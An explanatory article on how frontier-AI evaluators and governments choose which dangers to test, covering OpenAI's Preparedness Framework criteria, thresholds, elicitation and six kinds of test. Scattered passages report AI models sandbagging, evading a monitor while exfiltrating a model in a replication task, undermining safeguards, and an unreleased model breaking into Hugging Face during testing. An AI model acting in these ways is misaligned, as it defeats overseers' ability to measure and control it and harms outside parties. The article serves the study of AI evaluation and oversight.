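# How evaluators of frontier AI choose what to test: dangerous capabilities and persuasion

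## What an evaluation category is

An evaluation category is an area of danger, such as cyberattack or biological weapons, that evaluators of advanced AI models treat separately. Each category has its own account of how the harm could happen, its own tests, and a level of ability at which somebody has to act. The models are general-purpose systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the most capable are called frontier models. Companies test new frontier models before releasing them, and some governments test them too. Nearly every testing programme has categories for cyberattack and for biological and chemical weapons, but programmes disagree about persuasion.

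In Britain, the AI Security Institute does this work. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The United States has a counterpart, and by 2024 the two had begun to set up joint testing. The categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Those in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for models that speed up AI research or undermine human control. Anthropic published its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. METR, an outside non-profit, checks some of the companies' work. In March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage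 by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Where the list came from

Until 2023 most tests of language models measured things like bias, toxicity and truthfulness. In May of that year Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed adding tests for harm on a far larger scale. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a few non-profits, so the proposal had people behind it who could act on it. They gave a list, which they called incomplete, of nine dangerous capabilities:

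- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is under test or in real use
- self-proliferation, which means getting out of its own environment, raising money and running further AI systems

Some of the tests already existed. ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation, and Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

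Several of these abilities are not dangerous in themselves. Long-horizon planning, for example, is as useful for running a hospital as for running an attack. Turning the list into categories meant deciding which abilities lead to a definite harm. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models in five domains, which *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, lists as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning and CBRN. OpenAI and Google now both have categories for cyber-offence and weapons, but neither has one for political strategy. Google has a category for manipulation, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025.

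That last disagreement comes partly from different definitions of catastrophe. Shevlane and colleagues counted a risk as extreme if it could kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but also if it could badly disrupt the social and political order. One of their examples of such disruption was "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse". OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage.

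### Capability, propensity and uplift

Vaccine researchers need techniques for growing viruses in the laboratory, and someone who wanted to make a biological weapon might need the same techniques.

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. For example, a model has a capability if it can explain the technique correctly when a skilled questioner presses it. Propensity is how often a model does something under given instructions or in ordinary use, such as including the technique, unasked, in an answer to a student's general question about vaccines. Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with the model and what an equally skilled person can do without it. There is uplift if a novice with access to the model gets the virus to grow, while an equally good novice with only a search engine fails. Uplift depends on the person and on what else is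 available, as well as on the model.

Any of these can occur without the others. A model may volunteer a technique but get it wrong. It may also explain the technique perfectly and give no uplift, because the same explanation is in a textbook or because the hard part is manual skill. Most important in practice, a model may have the capability but rarely show it, since developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. That training gives little protection against a determined user. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records that its testers found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round refusals across many harmful requests, for every system they had tried.

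Evaluators who worry about misuse therefore start with what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. OpenAI accordingly runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons.

Propensity matters more when the harm might come from the model's own behavior. Google considers evidence about propensity when it decides whether the risk from a model that could evade oversight is acceptable. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, shows why evaluators need to consider both capability and propensity. The AI Security Institute found that models could sandbag when told to, which is evidence about capability. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier test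 runs for models that reasoned openly about underperforming, and found none. This is evidence about propensity, but it is weaker because a model might sandbag without writing down its reasons.

### Threat models and thresholds

"Biology" is too vague to test, so evaluators work from a threat model, a step-by-step account of who could cause which harm with an AI model's help, and how. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the path into five stages, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and it has tests for each. One category can hold several threat models, because a lone novice and a well-equipped laboratory would get stuck at different points.

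Whether a capability counts as dangerous depends heavily on who would misuse it. An explanation of how to grow a virus would help a virologist little, but it might help someone with one year of biology a lot. OpenAI therefore has two capability thresholds for biological and chemical threats, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

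No test measures either of these directly, because a threshold is a claim about what people could do in the world, and a test yields a score. OpenAI therefore uses "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached the actual threshold. A committee then weighs the rest of the evidence. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical level, so that a model does not pass that level between assessments.

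In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework itself, so the 2025 wording may change.

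### Proxy tasks and elicitation

Because evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon with a model's help, they use a proxy task, which is a safer task that needs similar skills, such as growing a harmless virus instead of a lethal one. The value of the test depends on how similar the skills are. If the lethal virus is much harder to handle, success with the harmless one exaggerates the danger. The AI Security Institute's 2024 post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore calls on evaluators to validate each proxy with specialists in the field.

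A model may do poorly on a test because it lacks the ability or because nobody asked it in the right way. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers discovered that it did much better on some problems when they got it to reason step by step. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. It includes rewriting prompts, training the model further on the subject, getting past its refusals, and building a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps.

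Elicitation can change a result considerably. In one experiment on cyber tasks, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points, and the improved scaffold matched the ordinary one's performance with only about 13% of the compute. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what others might get the model to do. The UK institute acknowledges that it may also underestimate models, since it often cannot train them further. Scores can also come out too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

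### Six kinds of test

The AI Security Institute uses six kinds of test, which differ mainly in how closely they resemble a person doing something in the real world.

The cheapest kind of test is a set of automatically graded questions. A tester might ask the model why a virus culture has failed, and a second model grades the answer using a marking scheme that specialists wrote. Hundreds of such questions can test many topics quickly, and human experts can take the same test to provide a baseline. But the test doesn't measure whether a user could think of the questions, understand the answers or act on them. The institute itself warned in 2024 against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

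In a long-form task, the model writes a complete laboratory protocol, the instructions for carrying out an experiment. The institute scores protocols from one to ten, and any protocol scoring below five lacks at least one component the experiment needs to succeed. The task identifies models that know all the facts but cannot combine them into a working protocol. The institute's staff also carried out some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check whether a good score meant a workable protocol, but this did not test whether a beginner could follow one.

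Agent tasks go further by requiring the model to act. It might have to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of text, or design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA common in genetic engineering. On the plasmid task, models learnt to find the right sequences in online databases but still failed to join them in the right order. Evaluators could easily miss this weakness if they only asked questions about plasmids. The test environments are still simpler than reality, so models that do well on the institute's self-replication tasks would not necessarily be able to replicate themselves on the open internet.

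In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get something dangerous out of the model. Some work through a fixed scenario. Others start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can help them get. Experts notice things that a marking scheme leaves out. But they are expensive, cover few scenarios, and usually try each one only once, which makes it hard to compare models.

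Only an uplift study directly tests whether novices succeed because of the model. One group gets the model and a control group gets the internet alone. In one such comparison, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. These studies show how people use a model in practice, including how they use it badly. But they take a long time and need harmless tasks, and no institute could run one for every danger on its list.

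Human-impact studies differ in that they measure how contact with a model affects a person, rather than success at a task. For example, they test whether a conversation shifts a political opinion or whether months of chatting produce emotional dependence. A randomised trial can establish that the model caused the change, but it provides much weaker evidence about what happens when people choose whether to talk to a model and are subject to many other influences.

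### Why evaluators divide the work

A single test for all dangers would be impractical because almost nothing carries over from one danger to another. Knowing how to tell a workable biological protocol from a hopeless one does not equip someone to build a simulated company network, and a threshold for helping novices with pathogens has no meaning for cyberattacks. Scores do not carry over well even within a category. The UK institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber work.

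It also matters which dangers have a category because time for testing is short. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, evaluators spend another one to two weeks testing by hand, with better elicitation and some red-teaming. Full red-teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks more. The company may be about to release the model, so the institute designs its tests and even drafts its reports before it gets access. If nobody has prepared a threat model and a set of tests for a danger by then, that danger will probably not be seriously tested in that round.

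Testing by category can miss dangerous combinations of capabilities, and it leaves out harms that no one has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues expected the worst scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, and a model could stay below the threshold in every category while the combination was alarming. OpenAI's own framework gives the example of a model whose strong cyber skills and ability to act alone for long periods might let it defeat the monitoring that the company relies on for every other danger.

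Shevlane and colleagues left out risks that depend heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. Persuasion is a borderline case. An experiment can measure how much a model persuades the people who talk to it, but its effect on an election also depends on who talks to it, what else they hear, and how many of them vote.

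## How AI companies decide which dangers to track

A company that tests its own models has to decide whether to track borderline dangers like persuasion. Each danger it tracks takes up staff time, and a worrying result can delay a release. Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, a danger must meet all five of the framework's criteria to become a "Tracked Category". OpenAI then measures the capability for every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold.

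A danger that fails one of the criteria can still become a "Research Category" if it could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI has committed to developing threat models and tests for these areas and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. But it sets no High or Critical thresholds for them, so no level of ability in these areas requires OpenAI to delay a release until it has stronger safeguards.

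### The five criteria

The risk must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. The framework doesn't require an estimate of how likely that pathway is. A danger can meet this criterion only if someone has thought it through, so dangers that specialists have studied for years usually meet it.

The danger must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt a test for capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A general chemistry quiz would not qualify, because many people who would do well on it could not make a nerve agent.

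The third criterion is severity. At least one plausible threat model in the area must involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold for deaths is lower than the tens of thousands that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safety measures for smaller harms.

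A risk is net new if nobody could cause the same outcome without frontier AI, using only the tools available in, for example, 2021. The same outcome means the same scale of harm, caused by the same kind of actor at the same cost. A cyberattack that used to need a team of experts would therefore count as net new if one amateur could now carry it out with a model.

Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, a company cannot excuse its own model by pointing to everyone else's. Suppose that a chatbot can talk a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, and that a year later three free chatbots can do the same. A fourth would add almost nothing to what is then freely available, but it would still add a great deal compared with 2021, so biology stays on the list.

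A rival's release can't take a danger off OpenAI's list, but it can affect how strong OpenAI's safeguards against that danger must be. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements. It must first judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

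Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or that it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to put it right. This makes sense for tests that a company runs before release. If a harm builds up slowly and is reversible, the company has time to notice it and correct the model, but it would not have that time in a pandemic. However, the company might not notice a slow harm with many causes. Such a harm could continue for years, even if it were reversible in principle, because nobody could show that the model was responsible.

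### Five dangers against the criteria

OpenAI explains some of its choices, but it does not publish a judgment of each danger on each criterion. Its threat models suggest most of the missing judgments. The comparison of five dangers below is based on those explanations and threat models.

| Danger | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
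| Biological weapons | Yes: a model could help a novice make a known pathogen | Yes: OpenAI has tests for each stage of making a weapon | Yes: a new pathogen could kill millions | Yes, if novices could not do it with the tools of 2021 | Yes: society has few defences against a new pathogen | Tracked |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, by a similar route | Partly: OpenAI relies mainly on its biological tests | Yes, but with a lower ceiling than biology | Yes, on the same condition | Yes: the injuries are immediate | Tracked, jointly with biology |
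| Cyberattack | Yes: a model could automate attacks on defended systems | Yes: models can attack simulated networks | Yes, if the target is a military or industrial system | Yes: more attacks, with less human skill | Mostly: damage is immediate but sometimes repairable | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Yes: AI research could outrun human oversight | Yes, through tests of research and engineering work | Probably, but the consequences are hard to predict | Yes | Potentially, if people lose control | Tracked |
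| Nuclear weapons | Doubtful: the builder needs fissile material and secret knowledge | Not fully, outside classified settings | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Research |

Chemical weapons are on the list partly because they share a category with biological weapons. OpenAI says it will build safeguards against both, but it prioritizes biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the two abilities rise together, but it might miss a model that was much better at chemistry than at biology.

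OpenAI also tracks self-improvement because it worries that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that new capabilities and risks would appear faster than people could find and deal with them. This case is unusual because OpenAI describes no particular event that would kill thousands of people. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One sign of the Critical threshold is that developing a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. None of this would be instantaneous, but self-improvement still qualifies for tracking because the loss of control might be impossible to reverse.

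OpenAI requires different protections for different dangers on its list. At the High level, biology requires tighter security and safeguards against misuse. Self-improvement requires only the tighter security. Cyber requires both, plus safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts on aims its developers did not intend. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, points out that only cyber has this last requirement. Its author was moderately worried about where OpenAI had set the cyber threshold.

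### Why nuclear weapons are only a research category

Nuclear weapons would be at or near the top of any list ranked only by the size of the possible harm. OpenAI's first list included them in a category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2025 the company made nuclear and radiological threats a research category.

One of OpenAI's two main reasons is that a chatbot would be of limited help to someone building a nuclear weapon. Basic facts about weapon design are public, but a working weapon takes much more expertise, most of it secret, as well as fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. Biological weapons have physical obstacles too, but a virus reproduces itself, whereas a bomb-maker has to obtain all the uranium.

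The other reason, according to OpenAI's 2025 framework, is that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". Anyone writing a test of dangerous knowledge has to know the right answers, and here those are classified. Testers without a security clearance might not recognise a correct design if a model produced one, and testers with a clearance might not be free to publish the score.

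OpenAI still works on nuclear and radiological risks. It trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building such weapons and tests whether the models refuse. These tests measure propensity, so they don't show how much help a model could give if someone got past the refusals. The company also promises to consult the US government about how to assess the risk, and to prioritize nuclear over radiological research because it expects nuclear harm to be much more severe.

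The case for the move is fairly good, as long as "not tracked" does not come to mean "not tested". The obstacle to measurement is mostly legal, and it affects companies more than governments, which have secure laboratories and staff with security clearances. A government could run the tests that OpenAI cannot, but the criteria do not ensure that it will.

### From four categories to three

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, the combined weapons category, persuasion, and "model autonomy". Only cybersecurity stayed roughly the same in the 2025 revision. OpenAI split the weapons category and removed persuasion, saying that its risks did not fit the criteria.

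OpenAI split model autonomy into three categories. Self-improvement became a tracked category, and the other two became research categories. "Long-range autonomy" covers a model that can carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" covers a model that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. OpenAI says that the three need different tests, and that the threat models for the two research categories were not yet mature enough for tracking.

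Two research categories, sandbagging and "undermining safeguards", had no counterpart among the original four. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving the people or systems that oversee a model and planting weaknesses in safety code. OpenAI treats abilities of this kind as threats to its other protections rather than as direct causes of mass harm.

The revision also removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the changes. Some praised the clearer categories and the new attention to replication and the evasion of safeguards, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were uneasy. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a medium risk. The revised rules allow it to release a model with High capability once it judges that the safeguards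 sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

### How other companies choose

OpenAI drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, and credits it in a footnote to its own framework. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, works backwards to the scenarios that could produce them, then asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios. To be included, an outcome has to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Four of OpenAI's five criteria are close to these, and OpenAI added the fifth, "measurable". Meta's method produced two risk areas, one for cyberattack and the other for chemical and biological weapons.

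Google DeepMind's method centres on how a model could cause severe harm, rather than on a checklist of this kind. When it introduced its framework in 2024, the company described studying the routes to such harm in high-risk areas, then working out the minimum ability a model would need to play a part. It calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines this as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce it. Before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level, the company reviews a "safety case", a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

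In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google's framework added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, to pick up less extreme risks earlier. These levels form a second tier, for risks below the most serious, whereas OpenAI uses "tracked" for the dangers it takes most seriously. OpenAI also has a second tier, but it holds risks that may be just as severe and that OpenAI understands less well or regards as indirect, such as nuclear weapons and sandbagging. A moderately harmful use of biology could therefore fall under Google's scheme but not OpenAI's.

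Google's approach to misaligned models has also matured. The earlier version was exploratory and looked for signs that a model had begun to reason deceptively. In the September 2025 version, as Flynn and colleagues describe, the company added further protocols for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and extended its safety-case reviews to large internal deployments of such models.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the level of protection to what a model can do. The October 2024 version, since revised, required stronger protection for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or automate AI research. It listed cyber operations as a subject for investigation but set no threshold for them. OpenAI had tracked cyberattack from the start, so careful people could disagree about even a familiar danger.

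Companies now also have categories set by law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of a Californian law and a European code of practice. Its categories are cyber offence, the four kinds of weapon, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Its definition of harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

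The legal list is longer, but the extra entries are underdeveloped. The document repeats the 2025 reasoning about nuclear weapons almost word for word. It describes as exploratory both its approach to manipulation and its risk levels for loss of control, apart from those for self-improvement. These are largely the areas that had not become tracked categories a year earlier. A law can add a danger to a company's list fairly quickly, but someone still has to work out how to test for it.

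### Does "measurable" leave out real dangers?

Under its criteria, OpenAI moves a danger to the list with weaker obligations if it has no good test for it. But the lack of a test doesn't make the danger smaller, and it may be a reason to worry more, since a dangerous model could pass unnoticed. The criteria also create awkward incentives, because OpenAI decides which tests to pay for and so has some control over which dangers qualify for the stricter list.

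As worded, the criterion requires only that OpenAI *can* construct or adopt a test, so a danger could qualify before anyone had built one. In practice the company seems to expect more. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, describes the tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", both of which a newly recognised danger would lack.

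OpenAI's treatment of self-replication suggests that having a test for a danger is not enough for a company to track it. Evaluators had been testing for a similar ability since at least 2023, but OpenAI made replication a research category rather than a tracked one because it judged the threat models immature. It also defined the category narrowly, to cover only severe harm that a model causes without using abilities from a tracked category. A model that copied itself by breaking into other people's servers would presumably count as a cyber risk. This avoids counting the same risk twice, but it leaves little in the replication category.

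There are still good reasons to insist on measurement. A threshold is useful because it commits a company in advance to act at a certain point. If no test helps show whether a model has reached that point, people inside the company will have to argue about it again before each release, when the pressure to go ahead is greatest. A company could also list dangers it had no way to detect, and look more careful than it was.

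OpenAI puts the dangers that fall in between into research categories, and its framework lists a "potential response" to each. For long-range autonomy, the framework calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. This partly fills the gap left when only the cyber category had such a requirement. For sandbagging, OpenAI would either find a testing method that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability. For replication, OpenAI would make it a tracked category.

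The value of this answer depends on whether OpenAI ever moves dangers from the research list to the tracked list. OpenAI says in the framework that it will review both lists "periodically", but gives no dates. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, receives the reviews of the research categories and can recommend changes. By contrast, in the governance framework it wrote for regulators, OpenAI commits to a reassessment at least every 12 months and to publishing material changes within 30 days. In September 2026 OpenAI was still directing readers to the April 2025 version of the first framework, so none of the five research categories seems to have moved up in more than sixteen months.

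It makes sense to require that a danger be measurable before setting a threshold for it, but not before paying attention to it. OpenAI's two lists follow that distinction in principle. The second list, its research categories, would be much harder to neglect if OpenAI set a fixed date for reviewing each category and published its reasons for keeping any category there.

### Dangers that nobody has identified

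The criteria work less well for dangers that nobody has recognised yet. The first requires a causal pathway, and nobody can describe one for an unrecognised danger. The 2023 framework covered such dangers separately. One of its five elements was OpenAI's promise to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", or categories of catastrophic risk that it had not yet recognised. The company's 2025 account of how it chooses its categories includes no such process.

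In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a long critique of the framework's new version, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk. He also warned readers not to rely on the framework's own list of changes, which he called incomplete. But he added that other AI companies were doing several of the things he criticised.

Dropping the search for unknown dangers matters because reviewing existing categories doesn't replace it. Reviewers of the cyber category ask whether the threshold is still right and the tests are still hard enough. To look for unknown dangers, a company might give a new model to specialists with no fixed scenario, or read through the model's transcripts for behavior that fits no category. A company that only reviews its existing categories can keep good track of the dangers it knew about in 2025 but miss new ones.

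OpenAI could reply that it still searches for new dangers, under another name. It says it chooses categories through a "holistic" assessment that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. Any of these sources might point out a new danger, which could then become a research category without meeting all five criteria. This is a fair reply, but it relies on outsiders to notice things that only OpenAI's own staff may be able to see.

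In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Cyber had been on the list of dangers since 2023, so a search for new categories would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. But staff who routinely asked what the framework had overlooked might have spotted the gap in OpenAI's monitoring of models under test.

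A search of this kind also needs staff. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### The revision that began in August 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was one of two events that led OpenAI to reopen the framework. The other came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its forthcoming Astra model. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not say what those safeguards should be. OpenAI drew up stricter security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

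On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Press reports called this a rewrite, but OpenAI used the word "evolve". The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

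The changes OpenAI described in its August statement concern when safeguards apply more than which dangers are on the list. The 2025 framework is mainly about decisions to release a model, although it also requires protection during development for Critical capabilities. The new approach is meant to cover training and release together. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models above a certain general level of ability use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work uses to run the models. OpenAI did not mention changing the five criteria or promoting a research category in the statement.

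Monitoring may still make the choice of categories matter less. The monitors check for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever task the model is working on. They can therefore catch a model doing something harmful that no threat model predicted. They help less with misuse after release, where a dangerous conversation about chemistry may look much like a harmless one.

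OpenAI has published parts of the new approach since then. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that a framework to codify such practices was in preparation. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists the company's safety publications from 7 October to 9 November. They include a revised Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* summarised OpenAI's protections during research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the 2025 framework by then, so that framework's five criteria remain its current rule.

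## How governments decide what to test

OpenAI decides which dangers to track based on how bad the harm would be and whether a test could detect the ability behind it. Governments also have to decide whether testing for a danger is their job. Some testing clearly is, because only a government can give testers with security clearances access to classified material. Other dangers may already have a regulator or may not interest the ministers in office.

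Britain and the United States have each set up an institute that tests models. The European Union and California instead list dangers in their rules for AI companies, and leave most of the testing to the companies.

### Britain's first list

Britain's institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. A government discussion paper had just divided the risks of advanced AI into misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. The institute adopted all three areas and added a fourth, safeguards, to test how easily people can get round a model's protections. It published the list the following February in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024).

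Under misuse, the institute chose chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattack, where it expected large-scale harm if nobody acted. Under autonomous systems, it examined whether models could copy themselves online, persuade or deceive people, or create more capable AI. Societal impacts covered how talking to a model affects people, and what they use models for at home and at work. Persuasion therefore appeared in two categories, as something an out-of-control system might do and as an everyday effect of chatbots.

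The institute chose the risks on its list partly for practical reasons. A risk had to be significant and plausible, but the institute also needed its own specialists in the area or a partner who had them. It had about two dozen researchers at the time. It could not test every model either, so it estimated which ones were most likely to have harmful capabilities, based on the computing power used to train them and how accessible they would be.

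One early study under societal impacts would be hard to place on the institute's list today, because it measured a bias that could affect a great many people but does not threaten national security. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend a career to each. UK AISI reported that the model recommended diplomat in 93% of cases and historian in 4% for a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose careers because bias there would have a concrete cost in lost earnings.

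### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also created a team to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

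Three months later, UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* explained how the institute chooses its subjects. The institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It gives no figure for either, whereas OpenAI measures harm in deaths and dollars. A risk needs to meet only one of the two criteria, so the institute can include harms like fraud, which can hurt huge numbers of people without endangering the state.

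The institute also favours studying risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse. If a harm is much the same whether people use this year's best model or one from several years ago, testing the newest models will reveal little about it. Finally, the institute favours work on solutions that a government-backed research organisation is best placed to deliver. For instance, an institute inside government can build a threat model of fraud with the police and intelligence officers who investigate it.

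These are factors to weigh, and a danger need not satisfy all of them. In 2025 the institute had six domains:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific ability that could help someone cause harm, including with chemical or biological weapons
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, including models that escape human control
- societal resilience, meaning how well the country copes as AI spreads through it
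- human influence, meaning manipulation, persuasion, deception and influence that people do not notice

Most of the 2024 list remained in some form. Safeguards moved into a separate research programme on solutions. Societal impacts split into human influence and societal resilience, which was new that year, and crime became its own domain.

UK AISI applies its factors loosely to criminal misuse. *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes the institute's planned tests of consumer apps for making and editing content, and raises concerns about models small enough to run on a phone. Many of these are far behind the frontier. The case for studying them depends more on the number of possible victims and the institute's access to specialists in serious crime than on how advanced the models are.

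To decide what to test within the domain of autonomous systems, the institute's staff borrow methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could combine to produce it. They break each dangerous ability down into smaller ones and write tests for those. For self-replication, this produced 50 tasks. In one of them, a model has to smuggle out a copy of another model while doing a legitimate job, without a monitor noticing.

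For crime, UK AISI started with a simpler test. It collected questions such as how to embezzle from a company without the auditors noticing, reworded them many times, and had a second model grade whether the answers gave substantial help. This measured only whether models would comply in a single written exchange, so a model could score badly for safety by giving confident advice that would fail in practice. The institute acknowledged these limits and planned uplift studies.

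Societal resilience is different because much of it involves no test of a model. The institute planned to collect data, interviews and case studies on how people and businesses use AI. It wanted to find out, for example, whether people rely on AI too much, whether many interacting AI agents could destabilise a market, and what happens when AI becomes part of critical infrastructure.

### The American centre

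The US institute started as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still tests the same kinds of model.

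The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to its page on NIST's website, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples do not include loss of control. "Such as" allows for other risks, but "demonstrable" favours those that testers can already show in a laboratory.

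The rest of the mandate is largely about competition between countries. The centre assesses how capable foreign systems are and how widely people are adopting them. It looks for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. It is also meant to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's five focus areas: adoption of AI across the US economy, international conditions that favour American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

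This helps to explain the centre's published evaluations, of which the three main ones from 2026 all concern Chinese models:

| Model | Date | What the centre tested |
|---|---|---|
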